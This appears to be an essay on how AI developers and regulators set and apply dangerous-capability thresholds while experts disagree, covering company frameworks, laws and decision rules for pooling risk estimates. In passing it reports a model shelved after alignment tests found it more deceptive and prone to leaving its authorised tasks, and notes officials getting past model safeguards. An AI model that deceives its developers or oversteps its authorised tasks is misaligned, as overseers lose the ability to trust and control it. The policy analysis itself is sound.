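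| OpenAI | "High" capability: the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | That safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk before release | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level", at which the model could pose severe risks without further safeguards | That the remaining risk is acceptable | Internal governance bodies |

Anthropic and OpenAI also have higher thresholds. Anthropic's covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", covers models that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development.

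Anthropic and OpenAI measure uplift from different starting points. Anthropic compares a model with the best AI of 2023 when assessing new weapons, while OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021 when assessing known biological weapons. Because both dates are fixed, small increases from one model to the next don't add up unnoticed.

Anthropic's "strong argument" standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, but Anthropic only recommends it for the whole industry and doesn't promise to meet it if rivals don't. Its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was firmer. It publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

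Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones will set the pace. But every company can use this argument at the same time. As a partial check, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of its directors, must approve any decision that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it has promised to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

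Outsiders have little say under any of the three frameworks. Anthropic has to get an outside review of a risk report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to its framework in April 2026. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts them as an improvement, but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement with limited accountability to anyone else.

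### Acting on a risk that nobody could rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic provisionally turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Its tests hadn't established that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but the company couldn't rule this out as it had for earlier models. The safeguards included classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content) and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic said it might relax them if later tests were reassuring.

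OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. It treated the model as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe harm.

The laboratory trial published six months later found no significant benefit to novices from models of that generation, so these precautions may have been stricter than necessary. But the downside was relatively small because both companies still released their models. The safeguards were also already in use when more capable models arrived.

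In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. Critical models need safeguards during development, so doubt about whether a model is Critical affects how a company trains it and lets its own staff use it, as well as how it sells it.

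Safeguards against an uncertain danger also get in the way of harmless work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately blocked Claude Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions when it released the model in June 2026. An older model answered them instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but for some scientists they made the model useless. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes asking it to rewrite a genetics program in another programming language, a request the safeguards rejected immediately.

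*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Starting strict and loosening later is a reasonable way to handle doubt, but a scientist whose question is blocked complains the same day, while an attacker who gets useful help has no reason to tell anyone. A company that adjusts its safeguards mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them too far.

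### Similar models, different decisions

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which performed nearly as well as the early version of Mythos Preview on several hacking tests. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos* that the only earlier model initially withheld from the public was OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019.

The companies' thresholds don't explain the difference. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity as one of its three categories of dangerous ability, while Anthropic's list of thresholds doesn't include hacking. GPT-5.5 has caused no known catastrophe, but that is only weak evidence that Anthropic was too cautious, since defenders with access to Mythos Preview may have fixed some of the flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited with GPT-5.5.

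OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was also based on something outside its tracked categories, which cover what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had cancelled the model's planned October release. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

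All this suggests that a company's published thresholds are only a rough guide to its decisions. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026), Mowshowitz predicted that a leading company would treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically had not. Mowshowitz also predicted that if a model crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. Mowshowitz would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even then, which is sensible because the company judging whether the model is harmless also wants to release it.

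### Thresholds that are hard to apply

Anthropic admits that its wording is difficult to apply. Its June 2026 system card (a report published with a new model) covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. In it, Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model crosses the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic treats its strongest models as having crossed that threshold.

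Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. In one exercise, two of three teams of general biologists using the model outperformed all three teams that included specialists. But the model was poor at coming up with original ideas and recovering from serious mistakes. Anthropic still restricted the model's biology abilities, because it thought the model might be able to replace top experts in a few areas.

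Anthropic revised this threshold on 26 May, two weeks before the release, to match the danger more closely. It publishes each new version with the changes marked, so outsiders can see what changed. But a threshold revised just before a close decision offers less protection than one set long before.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty" and kept the same restrictions. Part of the evidence came from only three chemistry experts, who rated the model's help with weapons. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third rated it zero.

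Anthropic handled another doubtful result differently. In a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run a campaign to influence people, a version without the usual safeguards scored within the range for one of the company's thresholds on harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people. Those are good reasons to distrust the score, but Anthropic had responded to uncertainty about Opus 4 by adding safeguards, and here uncertainty led it not to count the threshold as crossed.

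In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's account of a 16-hour biology exercise. No team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, although 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision, but asks what score would have changed it and doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The question about the score is more damaging, because no result can show that the company was wrong if nobody has said which result would count as crossing the threshold.

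The threshold for automated AI research has caused even more trouble. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out that new models had crossed it required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Its solution was to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This is a good way to avoid the problem when the extra work is small enough to do every time.

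Anthropic has since rewritten the threshold and admitted in July that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model now crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the speed of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

The July version makes clear that only the overall speed of progress matters. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that AI ability used to rise by 10 points a year. Other sources of progress then slow, so it would now rise by only 5 points without AI's help, but with that help it still rises by 10. AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would otherwise be, but the overall speed hasn't changed, so the company hasn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that a steady overall pace gives no strong reason to expect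 runaway acceleration. The drawback is that AI could be responsible for half of all progress before the threshold triggers any response.

According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have counted its threshold as crossed. METR's estimate can't settle whether it was, because a company could be working twice as fast as it would without AI and still be below the threshold as Anthropic defines it.

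### The US order of 12 June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the government cited national security. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) adds that the Commerce Department issued the order after officials reportedly found ways past the models' safeguards.

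According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given it no specific details of the concern. The order covered the company's foreign employees, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone. On 1 July, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the Commerce Department was lifting the controls. Patro writes that this followed a couple of weeks of negotiations. Fable 5 returned to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners.

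The government didn't publish the evidence behind the order, so independent experts couldn't test it. The details mattered because a trick that gets one mildly useful answer out of a model is much less serious than one that disables its safeguards altogether. Nationality is also a poor way to judge danger, since an American criminal could have used the same trick.

The court rulings on divided expertise would probably have been little help to Anthropic. The main US export control law, passed in 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the kind of court review that applied in *Marsh*. The government could therefore act within days on evidence it didn't have to defend in public, which is useful in an emergency but gives a company little protection against a mistake.

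### What the laws require

American state laws mostly let companies make their own decisions but require them to be open about those decisions. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that honestly judges a close case to be below its threshold is therefore unlikely to face a penalty, even if most outside experts disagree.

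New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires a published framework, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but will have little to check if the company promised only to use its judgement. Laws of this kind can therefore reward vague frameworks.

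Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments to the White House. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden of proof on companies. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and a company must argue for any exception. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, asks them to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable with a safety margin that allows for uncertainty.

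A scientific panel of independent experts can send the EU's AI Office a formal alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The European Commission can then demand documents and test the model. If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can require safeguards. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This process suits disputed evidence fairly well, because the panel needs only a reasoned suspicion to start an inquiry, and the inquiry can produce the evidence for stronger action.

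A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, would put the burden of proof on the government. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

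A court hearing would have forced the government to explain an order like the one in June, which is an advantage. But "imminent" is a very hard standard to meet for a danger that no one has seen. Anthropic couldn't say with confidence whether Mythos 5 passed its threshold for known weapons, and a government with the same evidence could hardly prove that a catastrophe was about to happen. The bill also fits poorly with Anthropic's policy, which suggests that third parties should decide whether a developer's argument for safety is good enough. An unresolved dispute among experts would count against releasing the model under the policy's standard, but would keep it on the market under the bill's.

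### Could perplexity be a yardstick?

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the yardstick they suggested came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

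perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Here n is the number of words in a test passage, and each p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) A model that always gives the right word a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

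Companies can measure perplexity cheaply, without first needing experts to agree about biological weapons. Perplexity also reflects improvements from better training methods, which a limit on computation would not capture. Computation is becoming a poor guide to ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some more capable than any before them. California's law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the duties that apply when a company releases a frontier model may not cover some of the most capable models.

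Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting the next word. A limit on perplexity would therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could make their models more dangerous while perplexity stayed within the limit.

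Kaplan also thinks perplexity is easy to game. Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of 80% every time, so its perplexity is 1.25. If the developer adjusts the model to spread its probabilities more evenly and give the right word only 50%, its perplexity rises to 2. The model still ranks the right word first every time, so it has lost little or no ability, but its perplexity makes it look much weaker.

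Outside testers could prevent some of this by examining the original model and combining perplexity with tests of what the finished model can do. The companies would still have to decide which score triggers a limit and which safeguards are adequate, and those decisions would depend on the same disputed judgements about harm.

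## How should a threshold be set while experts still disagree?

Companies and regulators can act before experts agree about the danger of AI by comparing the disputed risk with the cost of reducing it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, counting lives as well as property, and a safeguard costing C would certainly prevent it. On average, the safeguard is worth buying if

probability of catastrophe > C ÷ $1 trillion

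In the same panel of ten experts, two put the probability at 10% and eight at 0.1%. If the safeguard costs $0.5 billion, it is worth buying at any probability above 0.05%, so all ten should want it. If it costs $200 billion, the probability would have to exceed 20%, so none of them should. At $5 billion, the break-even probability is 0.5%, which lies between the two groups' estimates. A regulator who pools the answers with the arithmetic mean (2.08%) should then buy the safeguard, but one who uses the geometric mean of odds (0.26%) or the median (0.1%) should not.

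The experts' hundredfold disagreement therefore matters only if the safeguard costs between $1 billion and $100 billion. This assumes the experts agree about both costs and the regulator cares only about the average loss. C must also include the value of everything people give up for the safeguard. If a safeguard costs $0.5 billion to run but holds back medical research worth $10 billion, C is $10.5 billion, and eight of the ten experts should oppose it.

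### Rules for choosing between the camps

If an expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at p and the catastrophe would cost L, the expected loss without the safeguard is p × L. That is $100 billion by the worried experts' estimate and $1 billion by the others'. With the safeguard, the loss is its cost, C, whichever experts are right.

The standard rule is to minimise expected loss. The regulator gives each expert a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1, and buys the safeguard if

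(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) × L > C

With equal weights, the regulator pays up to $20.8 billion. The best objection is that nobody knows the right weights, and using equal ones means treating the number of people invited from each camp as evidence about AI.

A regulator can avoid choosing weights by planning for the worst case on the panel:

buy if (highest p) × L > C

The regulator now pays up to $100 billion, but a single expert can determine that limit. If one of the worried experts raised their estimate from 10% to 50%, the limit would rise to $500 billion, even if the other nine didn't change theirs.

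A compromise is to mix the worst and best cases, which *The Big Three* (2020), a guide to data science, calls the optimism-pessimism rule. If a is the weight on the worst case, the regulator should

buy if [a × (highest p) + (1 − a) × (lowest p)] × L > C

At $5 billion, any a above about 4% justifies buying. There is no agreed way to choose a, and the rule ignores every estimate between the lowest and the highest. If seven of the eight less worried experts moved from 0.1% to 9%, the result would be the same.

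Another approach is minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret, on one expert's view, is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the best option on that view. At a price of $5 billion, skipping the safeguard has a regret of $95 billion if the worried camp is right, while buying it has a regret of $4 billion if the other camp is right, so the regulator buys it. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies this rule to climate policy, where researchers disagree about which models are right, and finds that it favours faster emissions cuts.

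*Structural models for policy-making* (2021) shows that minimax regret and worst-case planning can lead to opposite policies. In the panel's case, this happens when the safeguard costs $70 billion. A worst-case planner buys it, but a regulator using minimax regret doesn't, because the largest possible regret is $69 billion from buying and $30 billion from skipping it. Both rules also base the assessment of each policy on a single point in the range of possibilities.

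Robust satisficing means finding an option that does tolerably well under every plausible view. If T is the most regret the regulator will tolerate, an option is acceptable if

its expected loss − expected loss of the best option ≤ T, for every expert

With T at $10 billion, buying the safeguard is acceptable if it costs up to $11 billion, and doing nothing is acceptable only if it costs at least $90 billion. Between those prices neither is acceptable, and the regulator has to find another option. Suppose the full safeguard costs $50 billion, but a partial one costs $3 billion and removes 95% of the risk. On the worried experts' estimate, the partial safeguard has an expected loss of $8 billion, the lowest of the three options, so its regret is zero. On the other experts' estimate, its expected loss is about $3 billion, compared with $1 billion for doing nothing, so its regret is about $2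 billion, which is below T.

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise two objections to robust satisficing. First, the rule requires an option to do well in a wide enough range of futures, so somebody has to measure how wide the range is, and that measure seems very close to the probabilities that people are assumed not to have. Second, it is unclear why anyone should settle for a tolerable option instead of the most robust one. They suggest that both objections may have answers, and in response to the second they compare the rule to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

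For AI, a bigger difficulty is that there may be no option both camps can tolerate. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of open models. Encouraging companies to release them spreads power and helps defenders, but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies has the opposite effects.

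These are the highest prices the regulator would pay on the panel's figures:

| Rule | Highest price |
|---|---|
| Expected loss, using the median | $1 billion |
| Expected loss, using the geometric mean of odds | $2.6 billion |
| Regret of no more than $10 billion | $11 billion |
| Expected loss, using the arithmetic mean | $20.8 billion |
| Equal mix of worst and best case | $50.5 billion |
| Minimax regret | $50.5 billion |
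| Worst case | $100 billion |

The prices differ by a factor of 100, as much as the experts' estimates do.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

None of these rules covers a danger that no expert has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities, from radical uncertainty, in which they can't even list them all. It argues that AI involves both.

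The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. In its usual form, it allows governments to act against a serious danger before they have proof. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, a version by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and concludes that it would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence of an existential threat.

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) works out when precaution follows from a more general rule. For a choice between releasing a model and holding it back, the condition is roughly

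weight on unlisted possibilities × advantage of holding back in them > weighted advantage of releasing in the listed ones

Suppose releasing a model is $10 billion better than holding it back across the listed possibilities, and holding it back is at least $500 billion better in the unlisted ones. The regulator should then hold the model back if the unlisted possibilities deserve a weight of more than 2%.

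The best objection to the principle is that surprises can also favour release. Holding a model back might mean losing a cure that nobody predicted, or letting a less careful developer take the lead. The principle is a clear guide only if unpleasant surprises are more likely or much larger than pleasant ones, which is hard to check because surprises, by definition, can't be listed in advance.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, invokes the precautionary principle for risks that companies can't yet assess fully. From that principle, it concludes only that companies should consider where current trends are heading when they look for risks. It also calls for measures proportionate to the risk.

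### The cost of a false alarm

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers both possible mistakes in deciding on a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. Wrongly continuing could lead to human extinction, while wrongly stopping could deprive a country of economic, scientific and medical benefits and leave it behind countries that ignored the treaty. Extinction is far worse, but the comparison also depends on how likely each mistake is. In the panel's case, buying a $90 billion safeguard wastes $89 billion if the less worried camp is right, while skipping it costs an extra $10 billion if the worried camp is right.

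Governments have overreacted to new technology before. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself a way into private messages, because it feared criminals would use encryption. Courts and officials later removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

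Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that restricting the best AI models gains only a few months, because models that anyone can download soon catch up. They would rather improve society's resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software. They accept that restrictions may help in the short run, and a few months could be very useful to defenders with a list of flaws to fix. Once defenders have fixed them, further delay has little benefit but the same drawbacks, so it makes sense to base the length of a delay on the work it is meant to allow.

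### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject most of the calculations above. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasters have no sound basis for a probability of extinction. An insurer can use the records of similar drivers, but forecasters have no past cases similar to extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from thousands of small impacts and the physics involved, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

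A forecaster's track record doesn't help in deciding whom to trust. Suppose one forecaster knows the exact probability of every event, and another does too but never forecasts below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score.

They also argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They favour policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and in their later essay they suggest early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

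Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who avoid probabilities still make estimates, only vaguer ones such as "negligible". Numbers also make mistakes easier to find than words do, including one of Hickman's own. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled attack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in 1,000 if that happened. These figures are inconsistent, because 1% of one in 1,000 is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the original estimate.

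A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the stronger reply that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong against a threshold that depends on whether the risk is 0.3% or 0.7%. It is weaker against the $0.5 billion safeguard, since the regulator only has to judge whether the risk exceeds 0.05%, though they could answer that all ten experts' estimates may be far too high. Their test also seems too strict. The safeguard fails it because the money would be wasted if the risk were negligible, even though every expert on the panel thinks the safeguard is worth the price. A safeguard can be worth buying even if the harm never happens, as fire insurance is for most people who buy it.

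### Asking experts what they don't know

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests measuring experts' ignorance separately. It gives the example of a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. Someone guessing from the visible sides would put the probability at 1/3.

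For AI, an expert divides 100% between evidence that a catastrophe will happen (F), evidence that it won't (A), and ignorance (U):

Belief = F

Plausibility = F + U = 1 − A

probability = F ÷ (F + A)

Suppose one expert assigns 25% to catastrophe, 75% to no catastrophe and 0% to "don't know", while another assigns 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. Both have a probability of 25%, but the Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% for the first and 99.7% for the second. The first expert claims to have nothing left to learn, while more research could easily change the second's mind. Lohn also shows that the two camps in the adversarial collaboration could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and still reached their starting probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. They would then have disagreed only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they didn't know.

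Lohn combines the estimates of independent experts using two rules that multiply their figures. Where the experts contradict each other, Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% under either rule. If they are evidence against catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3% under Yager's rule and 4.2% under Dempster's.

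These rules can give badly wrong results if the experts share evidence. If nobody on the panel of ten claims any ignorance, Dempster's rule puts the risk below one in 10²⁵, because it treats their opinions as independent. Lohn instead recommends a form of geometric pooling for experts who have read the same articles.

Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and varied results, and that experts are still putting numbers on something nobody can measure. The main proposal is to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers would help show where experts disagree, but they wouldn't settle what to do. With a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 50%, for example, the regulator would still be undecided about any safeguard costing between $1 billion and $500 billion. Plausibility also rises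 with ignorance, so a high Plausibility is a better reason to investigate than to impose an expensive ban.

### When is it worth finding out first?

At $5 billion, the regulator might want to learn which camp is right before choosing. Suppose one of the two camps is right, and each camp's share of the panel is its chance of being the one. Suppose also that an inquiry could give the answer immediately and without error. With no inquiry, the regulator buys the safeguard, because $5 billion is less than the expected loss of $20.8 billion. With one, the regulator buys only if the worried camp is right, and otherwise accepts an expected loss of $1 billion. The average cost is

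0.2 × $5 billion + 0.8 × $1 billion = $1.8 billion

The $3.2 billion saving is the value of information and the most the regulator should pay for the inquiry. If the safeguard cost $0.5 billion or $200 billion, the inquiry would be worth nothing, because its result couldn't change the decision.

A less reliable inquiry is worth much less. One that identifies the right camp 90% of the time is worth about $1 billion, and one that does so 80% of the time is worth nothing, because the regulator would buy the safeguard whatever it found. Even if the 80% inquiry favoured the less worried camp, there would still be about a 6% chance that the more worried camp was right, and the safeguard is worth its $5 billion price whenever that chance is above about 4%.

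Waiting for an answer also has a cost. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over ten years, the safeguard costs $0.5 billion a year, and a perfect inquiry takes one year. The average costs, including expected harm, are:

| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the safeguard for ten years | $5.0 billion |
| Do without it for a year, then decide | $3.7 billion |
| Use it for a year, then decide | $2.1 billion |

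If the inquiry took two years, going without the safeguard during that time would raise the average cost to $5.6 billion, which is worse than never inquiring. This supports temporary safeguards, provided companies can switch them off cheaply later.

### The most optimistic developer decides

So far, one regulator has been choosing for everyone. If several developers can each release a dangerous model, the decision belongs to whichever of them is most optimistic. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too many releases even if every developer cares only about the common good. If each of N developers has a chance p of wrongly thinking that a harmful release is beneficial, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

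1 − (1 − p)^N

In one example, a release has a true value of −1, and each developer's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four developers, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with six it is about 65%.

The same problem arises in reverse if any one of several reviewers can block a release. If a release has a true value of +1 and five agencies each have a veto, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is 58%. Adding reviewers with vetoes therefore prevents some disasters but also causes many more false alarms.

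To reduce the unilateralist's curse, developers can share evidence or each require a larger estimated benefit before acting. They can also vote. With five developers, a majority vote cuts the chance of the harmful release from 58% to 3%. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work.

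A vote among AI companies would protect the public less well than the 3% suggests, because companies that rely on the same tests tend to make the same mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues add that a vote only among those able to act may leave out people who decided not to develop the technology and the many more people it will affect.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that, historically, many people who defied their peers turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked classified documents about the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access would presumably have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

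### A procedure for acting during the dispute

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) says that no published set of AI risk thresholds is accepted by everyone, so it recommends a pragmatic approach that uses several kinds of evidence. A regulator can assemble a workable procedure from existing proposals, though nobody has tested the whole procedure.

The regulator should first identify what the experts disagree about. Experts who mean different things by "catastrophe" need a shared definition, those who disagree about a model's abilities may need a test, and those who disagree about how much risk to accept need a political decision. The earthquake studies are good evidence for this step, because their results came much closer together after researchers corrected a badly designed question.

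The next step is to calculate the break-even probability and check whether it falls between the experts' estimates. If it doesn't, the regulator can act without resolving their disagreement. The arithmetic is sound, and the US air-pollution analysis shows that an agency can do this in practice. However, a wrong estimate of the safeguard's cost can make the disagreement seem irrelevant when it isn't.

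If the dispute does matter, the regulator should set the triggers before the results arrive. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, describes a 2023 alert about two H5N1 bird flu infections in one Cambodian family. Officials had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. They found no unusual rise in cases nearby, so Panjabi advised against alerting the president. This is one official's account of one success, so the evidence is thin. Panjabi's proposed triggers for AI also need more work. One is a person without advanced training using AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert. Panjabi pairs it with independent testing before release, which would help detect the problem but isn't a response to it.

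The trigger also needs a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that, under the EU code, the margin should allow for models improving after the test, testers failing to bring out a model's full abilities, and people getting around the safeguards. The paper also finds that companies often leave the margin out. Suppose the danger line is a 15% success rate among novices, and the measured rate could be multiplied by 1.25 through later improvements and by 1.2 through better testing. The trigger should then be 15% ÷ (1.25 × 1.2), or 10%. Evidence that tests miss some abilities supports having a margin, but the size of the margin is mostly a matter of judgement, and a larger one causes more false alarms.

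Who should bear the burden of proof depends on argument and values. Kapoor and Narayanan would demand a stronger justification for a restriction that responds to predicted harm, falls on people who don't cause the harm themselves, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 arguably did all three. A reasonable compromise is to make developers justify skipping a cheap, reversible safeguard and make governments justify a long ban. The developer should carry more of the burden for a model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall it.

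Developers can present their side as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model is safe in a particular setting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that such arguments can't rule out unknown dangers and may create false confidence. The regulator should therefore publish the dissenting experts' reasons alongside the decision, with each dissenter's probability estimate and the result that would change their mind. Risk-management standards already call for organisations to record their assessments. Recording dissent plausibly leads to better decisions, but the stronger reason to do it is that later readers can check who was right.

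Every decision should also have a review date. The EU code requires companies to log how and why they change their frameworks. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter suggested reviewing the chapter itself about every two years, with rare emergency updates. Two years is too long to wait before reviewing the safeguards on a single model.

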